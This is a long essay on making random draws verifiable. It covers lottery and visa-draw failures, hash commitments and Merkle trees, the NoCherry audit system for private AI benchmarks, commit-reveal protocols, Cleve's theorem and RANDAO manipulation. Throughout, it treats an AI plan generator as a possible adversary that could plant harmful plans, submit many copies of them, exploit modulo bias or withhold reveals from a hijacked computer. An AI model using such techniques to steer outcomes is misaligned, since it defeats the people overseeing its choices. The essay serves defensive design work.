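A tester could also have caught Tipton's code without reading it, by setting a machine's clock to each scheduled draw in turn and drawing twice under identical conditions. Two fair Megabucks draws match about once in 14 million tries, but Tipton's code would have given the same numbers both times. With two draws a week, this takes about 208 test draws for each year of the schedule. However, it would miss code that responded to something the tester hadn't thought to vary.

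Tipton's attempts to collect a prize led to his arrest. A ticket bought in Iowa won a $16.5 million Hot Lotto jackpot on 29 December 2010, but nobody came forward for almost a year. Lawyers then tried to claim the prize for a trust whose beneficiary was a company in Belize, according to an account in Artful Living. Iowa's investigators had a shop video of the buyer, and when they released it in 2014, several of Tipton's colleagues recognised his voice. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2015, although the prosecutors didn't know how he had done it.

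They searched about 45,000 winning tickets for links to Tipton and found Rhodes's win in Wisconsin. Iowa had wiped the drives of its machines, but Wisconsin still had its old machines in storage, and experts found the code on them in January 2016. When they recreated the conditions of the four draws on the original machines, they got the same winning numbers. Tipton later pleaded guilty, and FOX6 News' *Iowa computer programmer gets 25 years for lottery scam* reports that the judge sentenced him to up to 25 years in prison.

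### The visa draw of 2011

Each year the United States offers 50,000 "diversity visas" to people from countries that have sent it few immigrants. By law, it must issue them in a random order. For the 2012 programme, almost 15 million people applied during a 30-day period in late 2010. The State Department was supposed to number the applications as they arrived, put them in random order by computer, and take the first 100,000 or so.

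When the results appeared in May 2011, entrants complained that almost all the winners had applied in the first two days. According to the federal appeals court decision in *Smirnov v. Clinton* (D.C. Cir. 2012), a new program meant to shuffle the applications had instead taken them in the order in which the computer had stored them, so 98% of the winners came from the first two days. The other 2% won because the storage system had filled gaps on its hard drives with later applications.

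The State Department had used a commercial statistics program successfully for years before replacing it. The Office of Inspector General's *Review of the FY 2012 Diversity Visa Program Selection Process* (2011) found that the tests of the new program checked only whether each region had the right quota and whether the total was correct. A program that does no shuffling can pass both checks. The department's independent verification team had no part in the work.

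Running the program twice on the same applications would have caught the error, because it would have picked the same winners both times. Checking the application dates of 100 winners would also have caught it. Even if half of all applications had arrived in the first two days, the chance that 98 or more of 100 randomly chosen winners came from those days would be about 4 in 10^27.

The department annulled the draw and held another from the original applications. About 22,000 people had already seen that they had won, and some of them sued, but the court ruled for the department. The court relied on evidence that the program had not done the random reordering the regulations required. A failure in the procedure is a safer reason for annulling a draw than dislike of the result, since an operator who can cancel any result it dislikes can choose among several draws.

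### What a single result can prove

In testimony he drafted for the Senate after the 1969 lottery, Tukey wrote that "Randomness does not lie in the appearance of a single result". A fair draw of one plan from 1,000 gives each plan the same 1-in-1,000 chance, so no result is more consistent with a fair draw than any other.

Anyone who tests a draw statistically must decide in advance which results will count as suspicious. If only one of the 1,000 plans counts, an honest draw will still pick it once in 1,000 times, so any test of this one result that can raise an alarm has a false-alarm rate of at least 0.1%. If 50 plans count, the false-alarm rate is 5%, and a cheat who wants any of the other 950 will pass every time.

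The result can still change how likely cheating seems. Suppose there are N plans and a cheat can always get the one they want. Let t be the probability, judged before the draw, that a cheat would want the plan that won. An honest draw picks it with probability 1/N and a rigged one with probability t, so

odds of cheating after the draw = odds before × N × t.

If observers have no idea what a cheat would want, t is 1/N and the odds of cheating don't change. If they know a cheat would want one of ten particular plans, each equally likely, and one of those wins, the odds rise a hundredfold. An initial suspicion of 1% becomes about 50%, which is a good reason to investigate but not proof.

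In Pennsylvania, this information came from the tickets, which showed that someone had bet heavily on eight particular numbers before the draw, so t was about 1/8 and the odds rose by a factor of 125. A generator can favor a particular plan without placing a bet, so it may leave no such evidence.

An odd-looking result is weak evidence of unfairness by itself. Pennsylvania's four-digit game came up 7-7-7-7 in 2010, and The Philadelphia Inquirer found nothing wrong with it. Each four-digit number has a 1 in 10,000 chance, but ten of them are one digit repeated four times, so a daily draw should produce one of these about every 1,000 days.

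The draft and visa draws were easier to judge because each produced hundreds or thousands of results at once, and observers had a plausible reason to look at dates. A draw that picks one plan produces only one result, so observers would have to wait for many draws. Suppose a daily draw always includes a harmful plan among its 1,000 candidates, and an operator who can cancel one result a day doubles that plan's chance from 0.1% to 0.2%. Observers who knew which plan to watch would need about 16,000 draws, or more than 40 years, to detect this with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing it.

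## Fixing the candidates before the random value exists

The grid operator has to close the list of 1,000 plans before the seed exists, and outsiders need evidence that it did. Suppose a source that nobody can influence publishes the seed at noon, and a published rule turns it into position 417 on the list. If the list isn't due until 12:05, the generator can put a harmful plan in that position, and anyone who reruns the draw will find nothing wrong.

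### Commitments and salts

The simplest evidence is the list itself, published with a reliable date before the seed exists. But the operator may want to keep the plans private, since they could help someone attack the grid. A hash commitment gives the same assurance without disclosing them. The operator hashes the list together with a long random value, called a salt, and publishes the result:

commitment = H(salt ‖ list),

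where ‖ means joining two strings end to end. After the draw, the operator opens the commitment by revealing the salt and the list. Anyone can hash them and compare.

A commitment is binding if the operator can't open it to a different list. With SHA-256, the operator would need two inputs with the same hash to cheat, and the best general method of finding them takes about 2^128 hash computations. A commitment is hiding if it reveals nothing useful about the list before the operator opens it.

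A hash without a salt doesn't hide data that are easy to guess. For example, a plan made up of 20 on/off switch settings has only 1,048,576 possible versions, so a computer that hashes a million a second can check them all against the published hash in about a second. With a random 32-byte salt, the guesser would also have to guess the salt, which has 2^256 possible values.

An operator who wants to reveal only the winning plan can commit to each plan separately. Each plan then needs its own salt, because opening the winning commitment reveals the salt used for that plan. If all the plans shared one salt, outsiders could use it to test guesses about the others.

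### Merkle trees

Separate hashes for 1,000 plans take 32,000 bytes. A Merkle tree reduces them to a single 32-byte hash, called the root. For four plans with salted hashes h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄, the operator hashes h₁ and h₂ together to get h₁₂, and h₃ and h₄ together to get h₃₄. The operator then hashes h₁₂ and h₃₄ together to get the root, which is the only hash that needs to be published.

To prove later that the third plan was in the set, the operator reveals the plan, its salt, h₄ and h₁₂. Anyone can compute h₃ from the plan and salt, combine it with h₄ to get h₃₄, combine h₁₂ with h₃₄, and check the result against the root. For 1,000 plans the tree has ten levels, so a proof takes ten hashes, or 320 bytes. The proof also shows the plan's position, because each hash in it is added on either the left or the right.

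The operator should publish the number of plans beside the root, because the root doesn't reveal it. Otherwise, an operator who disliked the result could claim that the list had held only 999 plans, which would usually change the position that the same seed selects.

### What to settle in advance

The blog Educated Guesswork gives three things to publish before a verifiable draw: the numbered list, the algorithm that turns a seed into a number, and the method of obtaining the seed. A fuller list, with the reason for each item, is:

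- The set. Anyone who can add a plan after seeing the seed can add one that wins.
- The order. If the rule picks a position, swapping two plans changes the winner.
- The rule from seed to position. Counting from 1 instead of 0 gives a different plan.
- The random source and the exact round. Someone who can choose among published values can choose among results.
- The deadline. The list has to close before the value exists, with some allowance for clocks that disagree.
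- The retry rule. It covers what happens if the source fails or the winning plan turns out to be unusable.

Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, fixed the round in advance when it drew the towns from which to invite people to a citizens' assembly on food in 2023. *So funktioniert die Auslosung* (Bundestag, 2023) explains that the randomness came from a NIST service that publishes 512 random bits every minute. At about 2 p.m. on 25 April, the administration set the draw for 4 p.m. and told the members of parliament responsible for the assembly. Someone who could pick the minute afterwards would have had 120 values to choose from in those two hours alone, which amounts to almost 7 bits of influence.

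Under the administration's retry rule, a town that couldn't supply addresses in time was replaced through a further draw using the same random data. Fixing the minute protects a draw only if the software and the list of towns are also final, since changing either would change the result.

### From a random value to a position

A common rule divides the random value by the number of plans and uses the remainder. Suppose there are five plans, numbered 0 to 4, and the random value is a number from 0 to 7:

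| Random value | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning plan | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Because of modulo bias, plans 0, 1 and 2 each win with probability 2/8, and plans 3 and 4 each win with probability 1/8. Rejection sampling removes this bias by discarding the values 5, 6 and 7 and taking another value. Each plan then has the same chance, and the draw uses 1.6 values on average.

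If the winner among 1,000 plans is a 10-bit value modulo 1,000, positions 0 to 23 are twice as likely to win as the rest, because the value has 1,024 possibilities. A generator with access to this rule can put a harmful plan in one of those positions and raise its chance from 0.1% to almost 0.2% without any information about the seed. With a 256-bit value, the bias is only about one part in 2^246, which is negligible.

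The replacement for a discarded value should come from the same seed by a fixed rule, such as hashing the seed with a counter. If the operator fetched each replacement by hand, it could discard an unwelcome result and claim that rejection sampling required it.

The seed should also depend on the commitment. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, follow a construction that NIST describes for this purpose:

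seed = Hash(S ‖ R),

where S is a statement published in advance, such as a commitment, and R is a random value that appears later. Two organisations that use the same R then get unrelated results.

The construction also makes it harder to cheat by registering many lists. If the seed were R alone, a generator could register 1,000 lists with the harmful plan in a different position on each, and the draw would be certain to select that plan from one of them. With Hash(S ‖ R), each list gets its own independent draw, and the chance that at least one draw selects the harmful plan is about 63%. That is still far too high, so the procedure also has to stop anyone from registering more than one list.

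### NoCherry

For audits of private AI benchmarks, Karamuk and colleagues designed NoCherry, a system that tries to fix the candidates before the random value exists. A benchmark is a set of test questions for comparing AI systems. Its owner may keep the questions secret so that they don't end up in training data, but then outsiders can't judge whether the questions are good. Showing outsiders a sample helps only if the owner didn't choose which questions are in it.

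An audit has four steps:

1. The owner salts and hashes every question and signs a commitment that contains all the hashes and the sampling rate. It also contains a, the number of the current round of drand, a public service that publishes a random value every three seconds.
2. The owner sends the commitment to several independently run servers. Each notes the time and accepts the commitment only if round a + 2 is more than a second away.
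3. When the value for round a + 2 appears, that value and the hash of the commitment determine the sample. Each server signs a receipt.
4. The owner reveals the sampled questions and their salts, and anyone can check them against the receipts. A sampled question that the owner doesn't reveal counts as a failure.

The commitment names the round because the servers don't communicate with each other. If each server used the next round after the commitment arrived, one could receive it just before a new value and another just after, and they could calculate different samples. Karamuk and colleagues tested this with three servers on a local set-up and live drand values. When the first and last arrivals were 1.5 seconds apart, the servers disagreed on the round in 30 of 60 trials, and at 3 seconds they disagreed in all 60. The samples almost always differed too, so an owner who had to show only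 one receipt could have picked the better sample.

With the round fixed in advance, the servers never disagreed. They accepted 807 of 1,890 submissions, and all 807 used round a + 2. Many of the rejected submissions were deliberately late to test the rule. Others failed because the owner's software had copied an out-of-date round number from a public relay. When the software also checked its own clock, the servers accepted 97% of prompt submissions, but 14 of 140 trials still failed to finish at all three servers. The experiments confirm that the rule works as designed, but the local set-up couldn't measure how often submissions would fail over long distances.

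### Several attempts at one audit

Fixing the round doesn't stop an owner from registering several versions of the same benchmark. A new salt or a different order changes the commitment, and each version gets its own sample.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 questions are bad and the sample contains 100. The chance that the sample misses all ten is

C(990, 100) / C(1,000, 100) ≈ 0.35,

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n. An owner who secretly makes five attempts and shows the best one escapes with probability 1 − 0.65^5, or about 0.88. This is the grinding formula again, with p = 0.35 and k = 5. Eleven attempts would raise the chance to 99%. If 50 questions are bad, however, five attempts raise it only from 0.45% to 2.2%, because nearly every sample contains at least one of them.

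Hidden attempts also make penalties less of a deterrent. If there is one bad question and the sample covers 10% of the benchmark, an owner who cares only about the average result has no reason to cheat when the penalty is at least nine times the gain. With five hidden attempts, the owner gets caught only if all five samples include the bad question. The probability of that is 1 in 100,000, so the penalty would have to be at least 99,999 times the gain.

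NoCherry gives each audit a name in advance, made up of the owner's public key, a label for the series and a serial number. A server registers only one commitment per name. The auditor decides beforehand which servers' receipts to require and rejects any audit missing one of them. As long as one of those servers is honest, two commitments under the same name can't both collect a full set of receipts.

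This works only if the auditor accepts only the agreed name. Keys are easy to create, so someone also has to tie them to real organisations. Karamuk and colleagues plan a deployment in which institutions join by invitation and get one identity each. For a daily draw among grid plans, the date would be a suitable serial number.

### Abandoned draws and retries

The benchmark's owner can work out the sample as soon as round a + 2 appears, before the auditor has seen any receipts. If the sample looks bad, the owner can abandon it, blame a server that didn't respond, and ask to start again under a new name. The 14 unfinished trials show that this excuse would be plausible.

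After the draw, the auditor therefore asks every required server what it registered under the agreed name. If any server holds a commitment signed by the owner, the owner must complete that audit or fail it. The auditor allows a new name only if every server replies and none lists the old one. An honest owner can fail the audit because of a genuine fault at one server. Using a later round than a + 2 would leave more time for submissions to arrive.

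A grid operator can't accept a failed draw so easily, because it needs a plan for tomorrow. If the winning plan is unusable, the operator could take the runner-up from the same seed or wait for a new random value. Both options give some influence to whoever decides which plans are unusable. Suppose this person privately ranks the plans from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) and can veto one result. Without a veto, the selected plan would average 0.5. If the person can already see the runner-up, they can keep the better of the two plans, which raises the average to 0.67. If the next random value doesn't exist yet, their best strategy is to veto any plan below 0.5, which gives an average of 0.625.

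Waiting for a new value is therefore slightly safer, but removing discretion over when to retry helps more. The rule could allow retries only for reasons that outsiders can verify, such as the shutdown of a power station that the winning plan relies on.

### Earlier proposals for public agencies

Combining a commitment with later randomness is an older idea than NoCherry. Boing Boing's *An accountable algorithm for running a secure random checkpoint* (2012) describes a way to choose which airport passengers to search. Each morning, the US Transportation Security Administration commits to a secret number. Officials then roll dice in public and add the result to the secret number to get the day's key. A fixed function of the key and a passenger's name decides whether to search that passenger. Passengers can't predict the decision because they don't know the secret number, and the agency can't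 steer it because it committed to that number before anyone rolled the dice. At the end of the day, the agency opens the commitment so passengers can check their results.

Karamuk and colleagues also build on *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), by Joshua Kroll and colleagues, which warned that a decision-maker could draw random values repeatedly and keep the one they preferred. In one of its examples, the US visa lottery, the State Department can't publish the list of entrants because many want to keep their applications secret. Publishing anonymous record numbers wouldn't be enough, since officials could assign a winning number to a favoured person afterwards.

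Kroll and colleagues proposed that the department commit to its source code and to every application. The seed would come from a public ceremony or from outside organisations. The department would then publish a zero-knowledge proof that the committed program, run on the committed applications, produces the announced winners. This kind of proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data.

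By itself, this would not have prevented the 2011 failure, when the department's new program didn't shuffle the applications. The department could have committed to the faulty program and correctly proved that it had run that program, so someone would still have had to read or test the code. Officials could also have added applications from people who didn't exist and later given a winning place to anyone they liked. Kroll and colleagues acknowledged that this kind of cheating is hard to rule out.

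### Published lists of possible panels

Citizens' assemblies use a simpler method that needs no cryptography. The organisers invite thousands of people at random and choose a panel from those who volunteer. The panel has to meet quotas for characteristics such as age, gender and education, so the organisers draw a whole panel at once instead of one person at a time.

*Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) describes a public draw for an assembly in Michigan. The organisers prepared 1,000 panels that met the quotas, numbered them 000 to 999, and used lottery machines to draw the three digits of the winning panel. A website showed the volunteers how many panels they were on. Someone on 47 panels, for example, had a 4.7% chance of serving.

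The German food assembly used the same method. According to *Citizens' assembly on nutrition randomly selected* (2023), an algorithm put together 1,000 possible assemblies of 160 people from 2,220 volunteers, and the president of the Bundestag drew number 187. The Bundestag had planned to send each volunteer a list of the numbers of their assemblies several days before the draw. Like a commitment, these lists make it hard for the organisers to change an assembly after the draw, because the people they removed would notice.

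Limiting the draw to 1,000 panels has little effect on fairness. In *Fair Sortition Made Transparent*, Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia tested this on 11 real groups of volunteers. With their best method, the lowest chance of serving among the volunteers fell by at most 0.21 percentage points.

They also acknowledge that onlookers can't tell whether the organisers have stacked the list. If only one volunteer can fill a quota, an honest list has that person on every panel, and so could look the same as a list rigged in favour of a friend of the organisers.

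de Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, propose to remove this discretion by drawing uniformly from all the panels that meet the quotas. The quotas then determine everyone's chances, and the organisers have nothing else to choose. Their program could do this for 78 of 86 real selection problems. There are usually far too many such panels to print, so organisers who want a public draw with three digits would still have to pick 1,000 of them first. The seed for that first selection would need the same protection as the final draw.

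### Whether the committed set is the right one

A commitment shows that nobody has changed the list since a certain time, but not that the list was any good to begin with. If the generator fills half of the list with harmful plans before the deadline, every hash and receipt will still be valid. It needs only one harmful plan to do this, because it can submit 500 slightly different copies.

Karamuk and colleagues accept that NoCherry can reveal the quality of the questions the owner committed to, but can't show that the owner left nothing out. Citizens' assemblies have a partial remedy, because volunteers can check whether they are on the list and complain if they aren't. Nobody has a similar reason to complain about a good plan that the generator never submitted.

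The operator can close part of the gap by auditing a sample of the candidate set before the draw. Suppose experts closely study 100 of the 1,000 plans, chosen by a random value that appears after the commitment, and can recognise any harmful plan in that sample. If 50 plans are harmful, the sample has a 99.6% chance of including at least one. If only two are harmful, that chance falls to 19%, but the draw itself has only a 0.2% chance of picking one. The audit therefore works best when harmful plans are common, which is when the draw gives the least protection.

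Much depends on whether the experts can spot harm in plans that have already passed the checker, and the harm may be of a kind that nobody knows to look for. The committed list can still help after an accident if the operator is required to keep the plans and their salts. If a transformer burns out, investigators can open the whole list and count how many of the 1,000 plans would have destroyed it. Two might be bad luck, but 500 would be a strong reason to investigate the generator.

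## Commit-reveal and the power to withhold

NoCherry gets its random values from a public service. Parties who don't want to depend on one can generate a seed together with a commit-reveal protocol. Each party commits to a secret random value, then everyone reveals their values, and a fixed rule combines them. The result is fair if everyone reveals, but the last party to reveal can compute the result beforehand and may withhold their value.

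### Flipping a coin by telephone

*Coin Flipping by Telephone* (Blum, 1981) imagines a divorced couple, Alice and Bob, who live in different cities and want to flip a coin for the car. In the simplest version, Alice picks a whole number x and sends Bob f(x), where f is a function that is easy to compute and hard to reverse. Bob guesses whether x is even or odd. Alice then sends x, and Bob checks that it gives the f(x) he already has. Bob has to guess without seeing x, and Alice can't change x after she hears his guess.

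This requires f to hide whether x is even, and a function can be hard to reverse and still reveal that. Blum's full protocol therefore uses squares. Bob multiplies two large primes, each with a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, and sends Alice the product n. Alice picks x, divides x² by n and sends Bob the remainder. Four different numbers give that remainder. Two of them have a Jacobi symbol (a label that anyone can compute quickly) of +1 and the other two have −1, so Bob guesses the symbol of Alice's x instead of whether x is even.

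Take n = 21, which is 3 × 7. If Alice picks 2, she sends 4. The numbers 5, 16 and 19 also give 4. The label is −1 for 2 and 19, and +1 for 5 and 16, so Bob has an even chance of guessing right. To cheat, Alice would have to replace 2 with 5 or 16. But anyone who knows both 2 and 5 can factor n, because their difference is 3 and their sum is 7. Blum assumed that nobody could factor a 160-digit n within five years.

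Alice learns the result as soon as Bob guesses. If she doesn't like it, she can stop replying and claim that the guess never arrived. Blum saw this problem and proposed a legal solution, in which both sign their messages and a judge can order them to finish. Anonymous participants on the internet usually have no such judge.

### One honest participant is enough, if everyone reveals

Suppose five organisations want to pick one of the grid operator's 1,000 plans, numbered 0 to 999. Each chooses a random number from 0 to 999 and publishes a salted hash of it. Once all five hashes are public, the organisations reveal their numbers, add them up and keep the last three digits.

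Even if four of them conspire, they have to fix their numbers before they know the fifth. Whatever their numbers add up to, the fifth is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 999, so the last three digits of the total are too.

The commitments also have to prevent copying. If only Alice and Bob take part, Bob can publish a copy of Alice's hash, wait for her to reveal, and then reveal the same number and salt. The total is then twice her number, so no odd-numbered plan can win. Including each participant's name in the hashed data stops this, because the hash Bob copied would match only data containing Alice's name.

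### The last-revealer attack

The protocol needs a rule for numbers that are never revealed. If it leaves them out of the sum, the last participant to reveal can choose between two results. Suppose the other four numbers add up to 612 and the last is 205. The last participant can select plan 817 by revealing the number or plan 612 by withholding it. If one person held the last two numbers, 205 and 90, and the rest added up to 612, that person could choose among plans 612, 702, 817 and 907.

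A party that holds the last j reveals can choose among up to 2^j results, which amounts to j bits of influence. If one of the 1,000 plans is harmful and the results behave like independent draws, the party's chance of getting it is:

| Last reveals held (j) | Possible results | Chance of getting the harmful plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.2% |
| 5 | 32 | 3.2% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 64% |
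| 13 | 8,192 | 99.97% |

One person may be able to register under ten names, so a long list of participants isn't much reassurance by itself.

The organisers can instead limit the damage by expelling anyone who fails to reveal and starting again with new numbers from everyone else. Ten conspirators can then force at most ten restarts, so they see 11 draws instead of 1,024, and their chance of getting the harmful plan falls from 64% to 1.1%. However, restarts take time, and an honest participant with a broken connection is expelled too. If expelled participants can rejoin under new names, the number of restarts has no limit.

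The order of revealing also matters. If an honest participant always reveals last, nobody else knows the result before deciding whether to reveal. The organisers could give the last turn to the party with the least interest in the outcome. This requires some trust, but less than letting that party pick the plan, because it can only choose between two results by revealing or withholding.

### Cleve's theorem

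Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, proved that no cleverer exchange of messages can remove this advantage if half or more of the participants may cheat. Suppose A and B exchange messages for r rounds, with A sending first in each round. At the end each outputs a bit, and the two bits match with probability at least 1/2 + ε. Then one of them has a practical way to cheat that biases the other's bit by at least

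ε/(4r + 1),

where the bias is the distance of the bit's probability from one half.

If honest parties always agree, ε is 1/2 and the bound is 1/(8r + 2). With one round, a cheating party can get a preferred result at least 60% of the time. Reducing the bias to one in a million would take at least 125,000 rounds. The theorem also covers a draw from 1,000 plans, because anyone can turn a fair draw into a fair coin flip by checking whether the winning number is even.

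The proof is based on what each party would output if the other stopped replying. Let aᵢ be A's output if B stops at round i, and let bᵢ be B's output if A stops after round i. Before any messages are sent, a₁ and b₀ are independent, so if they are fair, they match with probability 1/2. By the end, the two outputs match with probability at least 1/2 + ε, so the probability of a match must increase at some point during the protocol.

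Consider A's message in round i, which changes B's fallback from bᵢ₋₁ to bᵢ. A can compute aᵢ before sending it. An A who wants a 0 sends the message if aᵢ is 0 and then quits, leaving B with bᵢ. If aᵢ is 1, A quits at once and leaves B with bᵢ₋₁. An A who wants a 1 does the reverse. The biases from these two strategies add up to

Pr(aᵢ = bᵢ) − Pr(aᵢ = bᵢ₋₁),

which is exactly how much the message increases agreement. B has two similar strategies in each round, which makes 4r strategies. One more covers the case where b₀ is unfair to begin with, since A can then bias the result by quitting at the start. The biases of all 4r + 1 strategies add up to at least ε, so at least one strategy must reach the average.

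These cheating parties run the honest program and choose only when to stop, so better encryption doesn't prevent the cheating. For larger groups, Cleve splits the participants into two halves and treats each half as one party.

More rounds reduce the bias. In a protocol that Cleve describes, two parties take turns flipping r coins and use the majority result. Someone who quits partway through can spoil only one flip, because the other party finishes alone with random bits. With 101 flips, a given flip decides the majority about 8% of the time, and the bias shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√r. Beimel, Omri and Orlov report in *Protocols for Multiparty Coin Toss With Dishonest Majority* that, for more than two decades, the best known protocols had a bias of about t/√r against t cheating parties.

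Protocols can avoid the theorem's limit in two ways. If most participants are honest, each can split its secret among the group in advance so that a majority can recover the secret if its owner withholds it. Without an honest majority, a delay function can keep the result unknown until it is too late to withhold anything.

### When a deposit is too small

Organisers can also discourage silence by taking a deposit from each participant, who loses it by failing to reveal. Suppose the last participant to reveal would gain £1 million if plan 417 won. If the rule leaves out missing numbers, this participant can work out the result with and without their number before deciding whether to reveal it. They will stay silent only when silence makes plan 417 win, so they are certain to gain £1 million by doing so. Any deposit below £1 million is therefore too small to deter them, even though the opportunity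 arises in only about one draw in 1,000.

If staying silent leads to a completely new draw, a participant gains only a 1-in-1,000 chance of the £1 million, worth £1,000 on average, so a deposit of slightly more than £1,000 removes the profit. But that deposit doesn't deter someone trying to avoid a large loss. A participant who would lose £1 million if plan 417 won, and who sees that it is about to win, would give up almost £1 million for a new draw.

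The deposit must therefore exceed the most that anyone, including an outsider who might bribe the participant, could gain from the participant's silence. Large deposits also penalise honest people for accidental failures. With a £1 million deposit, someone whose connection fails 1% of the time would lose £10,000 per draw on average. And if the AI generator has taken control of a participant's computer, losing that participant's money may not deter it at all.

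### Randomizing the order

In *Commit-Reveal²*, Lee and Gee (2025) try to stop participants from arranging to reveal last. Each participant hashes a secret to get an inner commitment, then hashes that to get an outer one. Everyone publishes the outer commitments and then the inner ones. A hash of all the inner commitments sets a random order in which the participants must reveal their secrets, and a hash of the secrets gives the final value.

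In a basic commit-reveal protocol with ten participants, anyone willing to wait can try to reveal last. If the order is random, a single cheater is last in one draw out of ten. A group that holds five of the ten places has the last reveal in half of draws and the last two in 22%. Random ordering makes the withholding attack possible less often, but does not weaken it when it is possible.

The inner commitments also have a last revealer, who can work out the order in advance and halt the protocol if that order is unfavourable. Lee and Gee also built a version that cuts blockchain fees by over 80%. In this version, one leader collects the secrets privately and then publishes them together. The leader knows the result before it is public and could suppress it in any draw unless the other participants can also publish the secrets. Lee and Gee left the security proofs and the analysis of deposits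 for future work, so their design is plausibly an improvement, but nobody has established how large.

### Choosing who adds the next block

Proof-of-stake blockchains run draws like this constantly. Participants lock up coins as their stake, and a random draw picks who adds each block and earns the reward for it. A participant's chance of being picked is proportional to their stake.

Some early designs based the next draw on a hash of the latest block, which left them open to grinding. The block's maker could reorder its transactions, get a new hash and see who would win. A maker with 10% of the stake who tried 44 versions of the block had a 99% chance of finding one that picked them again.

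Later designs allow each participant only one valid contribution. eth2book.info's *Randomness* describes an early plan for Ethereum, the "hash onion". A participant would pick a random number, hash it thousands of times and publish only the final hash. With each block they made, they would then reveal the value one layer further in, which anyone could check by hashing it. Ethereum's developers replaced this with a type of digital signature that allows exactly one valid signature per key and message, so the public key serves as the commitment.

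Ethereum's current scheme, RANDAO, works as follows:

1. Ethereum divides time into 12-second slots, and 32 slots make an epoch of 6.4 minutes. Each slot has one proposer, who may add a block.
2. The proposer signs the number of the epoch and puts the signature in the block.
3. The network hashes the signature and combines the hash with the current RANDAO value by XOR, which compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ.
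4. If a slot has no block, the value stays the same.
5. The value at the end of epoch e determines the 32 proposers for epoch e + 2.

A proposer can therefore add either one particular value or nothing. Skipping a slot in the middle of an epoch does not help, because the next honest proposer changes the value unpredictably. Only an unbroken run of slots at the end of an epoch, called the tail, gives a proposer any influence.

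Suppose one company controls the last two slots, numbers 30 and 31. To keep the example short, let the RANDAO value have four bits and be 1010 after slot 29. The company's contributions would be 0110 in slot 30 and 1101 in slot 31. It can compute all four possible values and see how many slots each would give it in epoch e + 2 (the slot numbers here are invented):

| Blocks published | Final value | Slots won | Slots skipped | Net |
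|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0001 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Only slot 30 | 1100 | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| Only slot 31 | 0111 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Neither | 1010 | 9 | 2 | 7 |

The company does best by publishing neither block.

### How much a large staker gains

Alpturer and Weinberg (2024) computed the best possible strategy of this kind in *Optimal RANDAO Manipulation in Ethereum*. The strategy also accounts for how a choice can bring a longer tail, and so more influence, in the next round. For someone with 20% of the stake, a tail of one slot is worth 0.90 extra slots in the long run, and a tail of two is worth 1.66.

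The best strategy raises this staker's share of all slots from 20% to 20.68%, or about 49 extra slots a day out of 7,200. The gain is small because the staker holds the last slot in only a fifth of epochs and must skip a block to change the result. A 20% staker gets 6.4 slots per epoch on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.3. The better of two random results averages only about 1.3 slots more than that, and skipping a block loses one slot. Alpturer and Weinberg cite an estimate that a well-connected staker with 10% gets 10.08% to 10.15% of blocks in systems like Algorand, where participants draw privately. On Ethereum the figure is 10.19%.

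Nagy, Tapolcai and colleagues, in *Forking the RANDAO*, found a stronger attack that removes other people's blocks. Suppose the attacker has slot 30 and the first slot of the next epoch, with an honest proposer in slot 31 between them. The attacker builds the block for slot 30 but keeps it secret, so the honest proposer builds on slot 29. The attacker then publishes the secret block together with a new one on top of it. The network follows the branch with more votes. If the attacker has a share α of the stake, the attacker's branch has 2α from two slots of voting, plus a bonus of 0.4 that Ethereum gives a punctual new block. The honest branch has 1 − α. The attacker wins if

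2α + 0.4 ≥ 1 − α,

or α ≥ 20%. The honest block then drops out of the chain, along with its contribution to the RANDAO value.

The attacker has to hide the block before seeing the honest contribution. If that contribution turns out to be useful, the attacker can abandon the plan and lose only the hidden block. Longer runs of slots make other versions possible, some of which need less stake. The table shows the share of slots a staker can get:

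| Stake | Withholding alone | Withholding and forking |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.05% | 5.05% |
| 10% | 10.19% | 10.19% |
| 20% | 20.68% | 20.96% |
| 30% | 31.45% | 32.84% |
| 40% | 42.62% | 47.49% |

Nagy and colleagues left out some possible forks, so the true maximum may be slightly higher. An attacker with 30% of the stake would fork in about 19% of epochs. Forking also hurts ordinary users, because transactions in a removed block can disappear.

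### Has anyone done it?

Alpturer and Weinberg found no higher rate of missed blocks near the end of an epoch in a study of more than 125,000 epochs. Nagy and colleagues found that in the two years to October 2024, Lido, the largest staking service, had 47,694 opportunities to manipulate the random value by withholding blocks. In 12,883 epochs, Lido published all its final blocks even though skipping at least one would have won it more slots, after subtracting the blocks lost.

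Lido missed at least one of its final blocks in 80 epochs. If it had missed them deliberately to get better results, it should have won more slots than usual from those epochs. It won 746, compared with about 752 expected by chance. Coinbase won 222 from 71 such epochs, against an expected 228. This is good evidence that neither was manipulating the value systematically, but it wouldn't reveal a single well-chosen attack. When a proposer withholds a block, nobody else can compute the contribution it would have made, so they can't tell what result the proposer avoided. Forking leaves better evidence because the removed block is public. Nagy and colleagues found only two cases in which Lido removed an honest block, and it gained one slot each time.

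The incentive to manipulate RANDAO grows when some blocks are worth more than others. *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV* (Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg, 2026) modelled several ways block values could differ. In one deliberately simplified case, five or more blocks in a row bring a bonus worth ten ordinary blocks. A staker with 30% of the stake can then earn about 10% more than by behaving honestly, compared with 5% more when all blocks are worth the same.

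They also tested a penalty for missing any of the last eight slots of an epoch. It is heaviest for the final slot and rises when a staker misses several. Missing only the final slot costs 1.125κ, and missing all eight costs 9κ, where κ sets the overall scale. For stakes from 5% to 10%, they found the smallest κ that leaves almost nothing to gain from cheating. This κ rises with the staker's share and with the extra value of the blocks. Small stakers miss 1–2% of their slots by accident, but these misses rarely fall at the end of an epoch, so this penalty costs them less than a flat one would. A penalty set for ordinary blocks would still fail to deter cheating if one particular result were worth millions.

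In a forum summary, also called *Forking the RANDAO*, the researchers behind the forking attack suggest longer epochs and a smaller bonus for punctual blocks, but say neither would remove the bias entirely.

### Using RANDAO for a single draw

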